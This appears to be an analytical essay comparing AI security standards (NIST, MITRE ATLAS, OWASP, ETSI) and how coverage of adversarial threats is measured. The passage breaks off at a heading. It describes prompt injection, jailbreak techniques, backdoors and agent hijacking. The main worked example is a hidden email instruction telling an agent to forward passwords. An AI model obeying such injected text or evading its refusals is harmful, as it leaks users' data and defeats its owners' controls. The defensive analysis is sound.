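# Whether one standard can cover all adversarial threats to AI systems

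## Attacks on AI systems, security standards and the meaning of full coverage

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make that system misbehave, leak information or stop working. Some attackers use ordinary hacking. Many exploit the fact that machine learning models get their behaviour from data, so anyone who can influence the data, during training or later through the inputs, can influence what the model does. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published many documents on defending against these attacks, and sometimes someone presents one as comprehensive or asks for one that would be.

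In March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards institute, published an updated taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which classifies the attacks and gives them agreed names. Its co-authors included people from Northeastern University, the network company Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute. Two of them, Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce, wrote on the blog of Cisco, their employer, that many security leaders had no processes offering "comprehensive coverage of the entire adversarial AI threat landscape". They said the partnership behind the update aimed to fill that need while aligning how different regions approach the problem. Taken literally, the entire threat landscape includes attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

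That is an aim stated on a company blog, and the taxonomy itself is much more modest. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) present their terms as a starting point and say they have not exhaustively surveyed a literature that had grown by more than 11,354 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Anderson and Fordyce are among those colleagues, so they stand behind both statements. The two are compatible only if "comprehensive" means something less than "everything".

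### The main attacks

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that make a face recognition system miss the wearer or take them for someone else, and have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues recount that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of others to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. According to US prosecutors, one man later got fake driving licences past the same service's checks by using wigs.

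Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. In the classic case, an attacker sends a spam filter spam containing many words that turn up in legitimate email. The filter learns to treat those words as suspicious and blocks real messages until nobody can rely on it. A subtler attacker plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Poisoning can work on a large scale because publishers of training datasets often distribute a list of web links instead of the data, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the linked domains and swap the content.

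Extraction attacks get information out of a model. Given the opening of a text about a person, a language model will sometimes complete it with an email address or phone number from its training data. Even learning that someone's record was in the training set can be harmful. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis. Attackers can also send a model many queries and use the answers to reconstruct part of it or build a copy that performs about as well.

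Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who might tell a chatbot to play a character with no rules, or write a forbidden request in an encoding that the model can read but that its safety training didn't cover. In the indirect form, the text is in something the model reads. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing an instruction to forward the user's mail to the attacker, and follow it. The victim is usually the user. Both forms work because language models receive data and instructions through one channel, with no reliable marker to distinguish them. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

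Most organisations do not train their own models from scratch, which exposes them to supply-chain tampering. An attacker can publish a ready-made model containing a backdoor for others to build on. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both the customer's further training and additional safety training. An organisation can often audit open-source code for backdoors, but it may have no equivalent way to inspect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

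Attackers can also hijack AI agents, which are systems that take actions through tools, accounts or other software. An agent runs in a loop in which the model's output selects a tool and the tool's result goes into the model's next prompt, until the task is done. A malicious web page that enters the loop can therefore make the agent run the attacker's code or send files out. This is prompt injection, but the consequences are much more serious than when a chatbot gives a bad answer. In January 2026 the US government published a request for information on agent security in the Federal Register (2026), which noted that technical staff at CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, had already demonstrated the risk. The notice set aside weaknesses that agents share with all software, such as faults in authentication or memory management, to focus on the risks that the model itself adds. The 2025 taxonomy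 similarly leaves attacks that resemble traditional hacking to older classifications.

### What the attacker is after

NIST sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker is trying to break. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system. Examples are the ruined spam filter and an injected instruction that makes a model do a long, pointless task before it answers. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong output that suits the attacker, as with the stickers on the road sign. An attack on privacy obtains restricted information, such as personal data or the design of the model. Misuse applies especially to generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content, and means getting around the owner's restrictions on their outputs. Misuse may harm people who have no connection to the system.

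These objectives overlap a lot in practice. The index of the 2025 edition lists prompt injection under all four, indirect prompt injection under three, and model poisoning under three separate identification numbers. Supply-chain attacks have their own heading, though Anderson and Fordyce point out that they are not a type of violation. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) complain that the repetition makes the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use. They instead group attacks by technique, into eleven types. Neither arrangement is wrong, but the number of attacks a standard covers depends on which list is used.

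### Six kinds of document

People use the word "standard" for nearly any published document that organisations follow to secure AI, but these documents serve different purposes and few are mandatory.

NIST's taxonomy has no force of law, and its stated purpose is to inform other standards by giving them a common language. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft calls AI systems "SI systems" throughout, because an executive order of September 2026 has federal agencies writing "super intelligence" for AI, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

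A threat knowledge base records what attackers do. The main one for AI is ATLAS, run by MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. Its entries come from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack systems in order to test them. MITRE arranges them by tactic (what the attacker wants at that stage) and technique (how they go about it). A catalogue of cases has to keep growing, so MITRE (2026) issues ATLAS in numbered releases. Using it is voluntary. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call it "the definitive knowledge base" for attacks on AI, which is a generous description.

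OWASP, an international organisation best known for its list of the ten worst risks in web applications, publishes a similar top ten for applications built on large language models. This priority list is voluntary and deliberately short, so that busy people can see where to start.

Baseline requirements set out the minimum that developers and operators must or should do. The leading example is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, a European standards body with roots in telecommunications. It contains thirteen principles, arranged from a system's design to its disposal. ETSI adopted the document on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. These obligations apply to the standards bodies. Companies follow the requirements by choice or because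 a customer, regulator or contract requires it.

Management-system standards govern who is responsible within an organisation, how it assesses risks and how often it reviews them. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly issue ISO/IEC 42001 for AI and the older ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Both are voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation complies, and some customers will ask for the certificate. An organisation could in principle be certified without having a specific defence against any of the attacks described above.

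The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places legal obligations on companies based or operating in the EU, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and following it creates a legal presumption of compliance with the law it supports. The label "European Standard" alone does not create this presumption. ETSI's document has the label, but in the catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the document supports.

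### Four measures of coverage

A standard can cover an attack in at least three senses. It covers the attack by name if it mentions it, and by control if it requires a control against it. A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. The standard covers the attack in effect if the required control, once in place, stops the attack or limits its harm. Coverage is separate from reach, which is the share of AI systems to which the standard applies and whose owners follow it.

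Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose there are ten known attacks. A standard mentions nine of them, requires controls against six, and four of those controls work. Half of all AI systems belong to owners who follow it. The standard then has 90% coverage by name, 60% by control and 40% in effect. Counting every attack on every system as one case, it protects 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of the cases. Its publisher could advertise the 90% and a critic could cite the 20%, and both would be right. (A serious calculation would also weight attacks by how common and how damaging they are, which could move the figures a long way in either direction.)

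In published documents, too, coverage by name, by control and in effect can differ. NIST's taxonomy is broad by name, but it is voluntary guidance and requires nothing, so it has no coverage by control. It does describe defences, and its account of how well they work is unusually frank. On indirect prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues write that current mitigations do not fully protect against all attacker techniques, and they suggest that designers assume such attacks are possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. A baseline standard could therefore require every defence in the taxonomy and still fall short in effect. OWASP's list is narrow by name, but a small firm that would never open a long technical report may well act on ten items, so I would not assume the list is less useful in practice.

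Even checking whether a document names an attack takes judgement. Kiribuchi and colleagues list adversarial fine-tuning among the attacks missing from NIST's taxonomy, and the taxonomy's index has no entry for it. But the body of the document briefly describes "fine-tuning circumvention", in which an attacker retrains a model to remove its refusals. This looks like the same attack or a close relative, so whether the taxonomy covers adversarial fine-tuning depends on how strictly the reader matches names.

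Separating the measures also shows that advocates of a single standard are not all asking for the same thing. Anderson and Fordyce write mostly about shared names and shared understanding. Elad Schulman, chief executive of the AI security vendor Lasso Security, argues in SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short* that existing frameworks define AI differently, recommend different controls and are mostly voluntary. He wants one universal standard with auditable controls, independent certification and cross-border enforcement, and he thinks the main obstacle is inertia. His company sells into this market, which is a reason for some caution, but he is right that without an agreed benchmark, a company that suffers a breach has no accepted way to show that it followed best practice, and teams inside one company can end up following different frameworks. These problems concern control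 and reach, and a standard could do much to solve them without naming every attack.

Security standards could be used more widely, and even a complete one does little for an organisation that never checks its AI tools. Anderson and Fordyce cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to have the biggest impact on cybersecurity in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them.

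### Known attacks and future ones

"Can one standard cover all adversarial threats?" runs together two questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether a single document could cover every attack known today. The known attacks form a finite but untidy list, so somebody could merge the existing catalogues, attach a control to each entry where one exists, and publish the result. The difficulties are practical ones, such as agreeing where AI security stops and ordinary security begins, keeping the document short enough to use, and getting organisations in different industries and countries to adopt it. Comparing the existing documents gives a fair idea of how hard that would be.

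The other question is whether a single document could cover everything attackers will do, including attackers who have read it. Comparing documents cannot answer this, but there is theoretical work on it, some by the taxonomy's first-named author. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of any fixed set of mathematical rules, to argue that no guardrails can be robust against all adversarial prompts. In June, NIST (2026) presented a proof of this kind to support a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating.

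A standard cannot cover an undiscovered attack by name, but it can cover one by control. For example, a rule that an email agent may read messages but never send them without the user's approval limits the damage from a hijacking, even if the attacker uses a new trick. General controls can also be too vague to help. A clause telling organisations to "manage all AI security risks" covers every future attack by control, on paper, and may not stop any of them.

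## What the leading standards include and leave out

Suppose a company gives its staff an email agent that summarises incoming messages and can send replies on its own. Someone outside the company sends a message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to search the mailbox for passwords and forward them to a certain address. The agent reads the hidden text with the rest of the message and may obey it.

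Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, has had this weakness. Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending one email, without anyone clicking on anything. Fidelis Security, a security vendor, calls EchoLeak the clearest example of an attacker hijacking an agent's goals.

How much a standard helps the company depends on its purpose. NIST classifies attacks, MITRE records them, OWASP ranks the risks, and ETSI sets requirements, so their documents describe the same email quite differently.

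### Naming and recording the attack

Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST's taxonomy for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. They sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main division is between predictive AI, such as a spam filter or a road-sign classifier, and generative AI. The main text is about sixty pages long. The index has 36 entries but only 23 distinct ID numbers, because of the repetition Kiribuchi and colleagues complained about.

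The email is an indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), and it belongs under the privacy heading because the attacker wants passwords. If the hidden line had told the agent to write a misleading summary, the attack would have the same number but come under integrity. The company's security team can then turn to the pages on defences and their limits, but it has to choose among the defences itself.

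Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that have no attacker behind them, such as ordinary inaccuracy. They also decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends heavily on the application. Such a recommendation would probably have helped the company decide whether the agent should be able to send mail at all. The 2025 edition covers agents only briefly, in a section that begins and ends on page 54. NIST's November draft should cover them more fully.

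MITRE bases its ATLAS catalogue on cases. An analyst investigating the stolen passwords could file the hidden instruction under technique AML.T0051, prompt injection. Akamai points out in *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* that an attacker needs no special access to use this technique against an AI email tool, only a way to get text in front of it. ATLAS also has techniques specific to agents, such as AML.T0098, harvesting credentials through an agent's tools, and AML.T0100, "AI Agent Clickbait", building web pages or documents to steer an agent's decisions.

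ATLAS is limited mainly by MITRE's reliance on observed attacks and demonstrations. It leaves out attacks that are only theoretically possible and those that victims don't disclose, but defenders know that somebody has made each listed technique work. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of methods for breaking into ordinary computer networks, covers most of what an attacker does with stolen passwords, such as logging in to a payroll server.

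### Ranking the risks

OWASP (2026) presents the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications as a guide for developers, software architects and security teams, with attack scenarios and mitigations. Prompt injection comes first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information. Third is excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. The rest are:

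- supply-chain weaknesses
- poisoning
- unbounded consumption, where attackers run up the owner's computing costs
- misinformation
- exposure of hidden context, such as the developer's instructions to the model
- weaknesses in the databases from which a model retrieves text
- careless handling of the model's output

The OWASP LLM Top 10 has ten entries, and the document has grown from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Busy readers may read only the headings.

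Hundreds of practitioners voted on the order of OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10, and their vote carried 75% of the weight. The other 25% came from incident data, which OWASP used for the first time, drawing on 6,639 cases (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026). On the incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams defend against prompt injection so heavily that few successful attacks reach public databases.

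That may be right, but databases may also be classifying many injections by their results. A report on the stolen passwords might well list the incident as a data leak. OWASP's separate review of agent security points in this direction. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), prompt injection is the technique that links most of the incidents in that review.

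The OWASP list covers only language-model applications, so it has almost nothing for the owner of a face recognition system or a road-sign classifier. But it includes misinformation, much of which is the ordinary inaccuracy that Vassilev and colleagues exclude. Neither document covers everything in the other.

For the email agent, OWASP's advice is much more practical than NIST's. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, describes nearly the same attack. An assistant only needs to read mail to summarise it, but the developer has chosen a plug-in that can also send it. OWASP recommends a read-only plug-in, the minimum necessary permissions, and user approval before any high-impact action. Limiting how fast the assistant can send mail would not prevent the theft, but it would reduce the damage. The 2026 edition is blunter about prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's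 *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP now tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach.

OWASP's LLM list covers only models that are components inside an application. Once a model becomes an actor, with tools, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream effects, OWASP moves the risk to its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The assistant in the example therefore falls under the LLM list if it only summarises mail, but under the agentic list if it also sends replies. Yet excessive agency, which hardly arises unless the model has tools, is third on the LLM list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project's leads have added cross-references between the lists and say that neither gives the full picture alone.

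*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the agent list and linked most of its entries to real incidents. The first entry, illustrated by EchoLeak, is agent goal hijack, which Microsoft describes as redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. Other entries include misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of the agent's identity and privileges, poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, and failures that spread from one automated system to the next. The last entry, rogue agents, does not require an attacker.

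The email could fall under several of these entries. The hidden line hijacks the agent's goal, and forwarding the passwords misuses a legitimate tool. If the agent also saves the line in its memory and obeys it again next week, that is memory poisoning. OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten entries.

OWASP has two lists because Sotiropoulos and colleagues thought, reasonably, that agents needed deeper treatment than an entry on excessive agency could give. Their review board included Vassilev and Anderson, two co-authors of the NIST taxonomy, so the split did not come from a lack of contact with NIST. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had also taken on the Agent Control Standard, a document meant to help organisations enforce limits on agents while they run.

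### What ETSI requires

EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline standard, is the only one of these documents with requirements that an organisation can meet or fail to meet. The requirements fill six of its sixteen pages. They apply to AI models and systems in general, including generative AI, and most are assigned to three groups: developers, system operators (who deploy the AI) and data custodians (who control the data). One organisation can be all three. In the example, the agent's vendor is the developer, the company is the system operator and the staff are end-users, who have almost no duties under the standard.

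The thirteen principles fall into five phases of a system's life and contain 72 numbered provisions. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of these provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
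| Secure development | 5–9 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Many of ETSI's recommendations concern finding weaknesses or noticing an attack. ETSI requires security testing before release but only recommends using independent testers. It also recommends, but does not require, that developers check whether a model's outputs give users unintended influence over the system. Operators must keep logs, but reading them is optional. Four of the five provisions on human responsibility are also recommendations.

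An organisation needs no other document to conform to EN 304 223. ETSI lists 25 related publications, including NIST's taxonomy and MITRE's mitigations, and classes all of them as useful but not required. In this limited sense EN 304 223 is already a single standard, and it is the best evidence that a short, self-contained one is possible.

The ETSI standard has one outright exclusion, for academics who build and test AI systems purely for research, with no intention of deploying them. This seems reasonable for models that never leave the laboratory, which have few attackers, but academics also publish models that other people build products on. Whoever adapts such a model becomes the developer under ETSI's definitions. System operators who choose a poorly documented model have to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls, and anyone who intends to use a released model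 has to evaluate it again. The exclusion therefore shifts the work to people downstream, who may be unable to find a backdoor. ETSI mentions only academics, so it is also unclear whether the exclusion covers a company's own research models.

ETSI makes a vaguer exception for open-source models, noting that some of the developers' provisions are "less applicable" to them without identifying which. One provision refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for the rules on open source, but that clause does not mention the subject.

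Provision 5.1.2-2 of the ETSI standard requires developers and system operators to design and implement AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI lists no exceptions or specific attacks, so on paper the requirement covers everything. But in provision 5.1.3-4, ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after organisations have applied controls.

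The standard does not define "withstand". If the word means that no attack succeeds, these provisions contradict each other and nobody can honestly claim to conform to 5.1.2-2. If it means that a system should keep working and limit the damage, the provisions are compatible, and ETSI presumably intended this meaning. After the theft, the vendor could argue that the agent withstood the attack because it leaked only one mailbox, and the company could argue that it did not. An assessor would have to choose an interpretation, and ETSI's guidance for assessors is in a separate specification, TS 104 216.

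### The email agent under EN 304 223

The phrase "indirect prompt injection" occurs once in the standard, in the introduction, where ETSI gives it as one reason why AI needs special attention. None of the 72 provisions contains that phrase or the word "agent". Provision 5.1.3-1, on threat modelling, names three attacks, but only in a recommendation (a "should" sentence): data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in that data).

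The email still falls under several requirements. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and the hidden line certainly fits this definition. Under 5.1.2-2, the vendor and the company therefore have to build an agent that withstands it, by whatever means they choose.

Provision 5.1.2-6 is narrower and more useful. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system that interacts with other systems only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. If the agent only summarised mail, it wouldn't need to send any, and the attack would fail. But this agent answers mail, so the provision allows it to send messages. The risk assessment might lead the company to have a person approve each message, but ETSI doesn't require that. It only recommends, in 5.1.4-1, that designers make human oversight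 possible.

Some practitioners use a stricter test. The researcher Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world the "lethal trifecta", because one injected prompt can turn any agent with all three into a tool for stealing data. As Help Net Security describes it, Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have two of the three and requires a human in the loop if it has all three. The email agent has all three, so Meta's rule would not let it send mail unsupervised, while ETSI's provision would, because each permission is necessary for its job. A developer who checks permissions one at a time can miss the danger of combining them.

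Under 5.2.1-4.1, developers, operators and data custodians must check and sanitise data and inputs "when designing the model", and again when they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Read literally, this does not require them to screen each email as it arrives. A broader reading might include live email, but screening would still be difficult because ordinary emails also contain instructions, such as "Please forward this to Anna".

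When developers identify a threat they cannot resolve, such as indirect prompt injection, Provision 5.1.3-2 requires the vendor to tell the company and the company to tell its staff. The staff would then know that hidden text can manipulate the agent. This would help someone who has to approve each outgoing message, but not someone whose agent replies on its own.

Finally, under 5.4.2-1 the company must log the actions of the system and its users. Investigators could then work out which message the agent read and what it sent afterwards. But 5.4.2-2 only recommends analysing the logs for anomalies, so the company could log everything required and still not learn of the theft until someone else reported it.

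The standard names this attack only in its introduction, which creates no obligations, but several binding provisions require controls that apply to it. Whether the standard is effective against the attack depends mostly on whether the company lets the agent send mail without approval, and ETSI leaves that decision to the company. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 also allows operators to weigh the cost of a control against their own "corporate risk tolerance".

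EN 304 223 is useful despite these gaps. A vendor that had never thought about permissions or logging would build a much safer agent by following it. ETSI calls it a baseline, so it isn't meant to cover everything. The risk is that a buyer will see "European Standard" on a brochure and conclude that the agent is safe against malicious email.

### Attacks that fall between documents

Each publisher has sensible reasons for its limits, but an organisation that relies on one document can miss attacks covered in another. In March 2026, an attacker's backdoored version of LiteLLM, a program that connects many agent frameworks to language models, was available for three hours on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Help Net Security reports that it was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. LiteLLM contains no model, and the only supply-chain attack in NIST's index is model poisoning, so a company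 that had planned its defences from that index alone could easily have missed this attack. OWASP has a supply-chain entry on both of its lists, and ETSI requires secure software supply-chain processes.

Misuse is harder to classify. Instead of attacking the company's agent, the attacker might use their own agent to write the malicious emails and break into the network. NIST's January 2026 request for comments on agent security left out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. NIST's taxonomy includes misuse only when the attacker gets around the model owner's restrictions, so it covers an attacker who tricks a commercial model into helping but not one who runs an unrestricted model at home.

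ATT&CK would be the natural place to record what such attackers do, but it fits them imperfectly. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises a study by the AI company Anthropic of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. Two-thirds of these users used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 used it for the harder task of moving through a network after breaking in. The least skilled attackers used about 16 of ATT&CK's techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer a good guide to how dangerous an attacker is.

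Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes AI-enabled attackers dangerous. It studied only its own users, and only cases with enough detail, but the small difference between novices and experts is striking. When the attacker uses an unrestricted model, this seems to be a problem for cybersecurity standards in general, since the target is not an AI system. That is less clear for commercial models, where an attacker may first have to defeat the model's refusals, which is itself an attack on an AI system.

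Parnes (2026) points out in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US guidance of October 2026 on agent incidents does not count actions caused by an attacker's instructions. Guidance on misbehaving agents can therefore miss an attack that reaches the agent by email.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. In a couple of sentences, ETSI could name indirect prompt injection in a provision and require a person's approval before an agent sends private data outside the organisation. OWASP could merge its lists. Much of the matching between publishers also exists already. An OWASP appendix maps its ten LLM risks to nine outside frameworks, by Invicti's count.

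Other gaps arise because the documents have different purposes. A taxonomy is more useful if it includes attacks that nobody knows how to stop, because researchers and defenders need to know about them. Including those attacks in a requirements document would force ETSI to demand a defence that does not exist, or to use a word like "withstand" and leave assessors to work out what it means. Combining a catalogue and requirements in a single volume would give organisations one document to follow, but the catalogue would still contain attacks that the requirements did not adequately address.

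## How coverage is measured and what audits have found

People who compare security documents often express the gaps as a percentage. An auditor lists threats, scores each document against each threat, and reports the share on which the document reaches some threshold. The resulting percentage depends almost entirely on which threats are listed and where the threshold is set.

Suppose an auditor rates a document weak, moderate or strong on each of ten threats, and the document gets five moderate ratings, one strong and four weak. It covers 60% of the threats if a moderate rating counts as coverage and 10% if only a strong rating does.

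If the auditor adds ten threats against AI agents to the list and the document covers two of them, its coverage falls from 60% to 40% (8 of 20), even though its text has not changed. The figure also depends on how the auditor groups the threats. Merging the four uncovered threats on the original list into one would raise coverage to 86% (6 of 7), while splitting each of them into three would lower it to 33% (6 of 18). All of these figures treat every threat as equally important. If the six covered threats account for only a fifth of real attacks, the document covers 60% of the original list but 20% of the attacks.

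The method is still useful for fairly comparing two documents scored against the same list, at least on the matters in that list. The item-by-item scores also help an organisation find where it needs more guidance, but the percentage can be misleading when quoted without them.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, applied the method to 16 frameworks. They scored each framework on 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents delegate work to each other and share tools and memory. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 meant a direct and specific mitigation. They counted a threat as covered if the score was 2 or more.

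OWASP's list for agents came first, covering 126 threats. A generative AI toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) tied for second with ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model with matching defences by two researchers at Amazon Web Services. MITRE ATLAS was fourth. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to all kinds of AI risk, covered 48.7%, and the Defense Innovation Unit's responsible-AI guidelines came last with 6.2%.

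| Framework | Score of 2 or 3 | Score of 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for agents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| CDAO toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

Raising the threshold to 3 moves ATLAS from fourth place to second. It also turns a fairly encouraging result into a poor one, since even the best framework gives direct, specific advice on only 28 of the 193 threats. Neither threshold is obviously right, because a company with its own security engineers can do a lot with general advice, while a small firm probably needs to be told what to install or switch off.

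Average scores can also overstate coverage because the scale runs from 1 to 3, so a framework that ignored every threat would still average 1. OWASP's average of 1.798 is only 40% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top, although it is 60% of the maximum score.

In their abstract, Nguyen and colleagues also write that no framework achieves "majority coverage of any single category". That can't be literally true, given that OWASP's list covers 65.3% of the threats overall. The overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for nine threat categories, so the list must cover at least 65.3% of the threats in at least one of them. The paper's scores show that the list covers a majority of the 19 threats to agents' identity and provenance. Its average score on those is 2.16, which is possible only if it scores at least 2 on 11 or more of them.

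The claim makes more sense as a statement about the average across all 16 frameworks. The best-covered category, memory poisoning, averages 1.578, and Nguyen and colleagues treat 1.6 as the point where a majority of frameworks give meaningful guidance. So the typical framework is weak in every category, while the best ones cover most of several categories. Even this weaker claim depends on the choice of 1.6. If no framework scored a 3, an average of 1.578 would mean that 58% of the scores were 2s, which is a majority even though the average is below 1.6.

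### Who writes the list

Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each component, rather than collecting threats from incidents. The first pass produced about 1,700 candidates. An expert with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed these for plausibility, and the researchers revised or removed those that were redundant or out of scope. Their disclaimer describes the threats as plausible attack routes that do not necessarily correspond to anything seen in practice.

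The prompts also told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems. The researchers wanted to avoid repeating NIST's work, and their only examples of what not to repeat are NIST publications, including the 2025 taxonomy and the Risk Management Framework.

This was a reasonable way to find out what is new about multi-agent systems, which NIST had asked about in the request that prompted the study. But it biases the scores against NIST, because the list leaves out much of what NIST's documents cover best. If the list also had 100 threats to single systems and the Risk Management Framework covered 80 of them, the framework's score would rise from 94 out of 193 (49%) to 174 out of 293 (59%).

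The threat list, by contrast, is probably biased in OWASP's favour. A language model has very likely been trained on OWASP's lists, so some of the threats it proposes may be OWASP's own entries reworded. OWASP's agent list was also written for agents, unlike most of the other frameworks. The ranking of the frameworks is therefore less informative than it looks. Bias is less able to explain the low share of 3s, since even the framework the list favours most got only 14.5%.

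Coverage scores also depend on how many items the list gives each threat. It has 34 items on non-determinism (the same agent may behave differently on different runs) and only 7 on injection. OWASP's review of agent incidents found prompt injection behind most of them, but if a framework handled injection very well, that would count for less than 4% of the list. Non-determinism, the category in which the frameworks do worst, is largely a property of language models that makes security harder to check. Attackers may exploit it, but many of those items would be problems even without an attacker.

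Five threats scored no higher than 1 under any framework. Three of them concern Monte Carlo tree search and hierarchical task networks, so they matter only for agents that use those planning methods. Another is a catch-all entry, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which seems too open-ended for any document to offer a direct and specific mitigation.

Other auditors have a similar problem. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) rates the coverage of existing frameworks with entries such as "yes" and "partial", and offers Cisco's own framework as the way to fill the gaps. The gaps may well be real, but a company making such a comparison will naturally choose the headings it thinks important, and it will have built its own framework around the same ones.

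When a checklist uses broad categories, a defence can get a mark in one while covering only part of it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares twelve defences for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Two of them, enterprise security frameworks and zero-trust principles (verify every request, trust nothing by default), have a mark in all seven threat categories, but each gets a coverage score of only 30%. No defence scores above 34%, and the highest scorer is a benchmark, which tests for weaknesses but does not stop attacks.

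*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) is unusually clear about what its coverage figures mean. It compares its test attacks with 25 OWASP threat categories and reports that they represent 11 and partly cover another three. A category counts as represented if at least one test attack falls in it, which the paper calls "a claim about presence rather than exhaustive coverage of every variant". Most coverage tables would be more useful with a similar explanation.

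An auditor can avoid inventing threats by starting from attacks that happened. *Closing the Chain* (2025) does this for the software supply chain. It uses threat-intelligence reports to break three cases, SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils, into their component events. It maps the events to attack techniques and the techniques to the tasks that would mitigate them, then checks which of those tasks appear in ten security frameworks. P-SSCRM, an academic framework, has 73 tasks and SLSA, an industry framework, has 6, but a long framework could still omit the task that would have mattered in these three cases.

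This method includes only real attacks, but three famous ones are a small sample, and all of them are in the past. A much larger sample has problems too. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), by two members of OWASP's working group, checks the experts' ranking against a large body of incidents. The analysts couldn't read thousands of reports closely, so they used a classifier to sort them, and they had to measure its accuracy and build a statistical model before they could rank the threats. Incident data also leaves out attacks that victims never report. A list of hypothetical threats doesn't depend on reports, but it may include threats that never matter.

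### An audit that counts flaws in the wording

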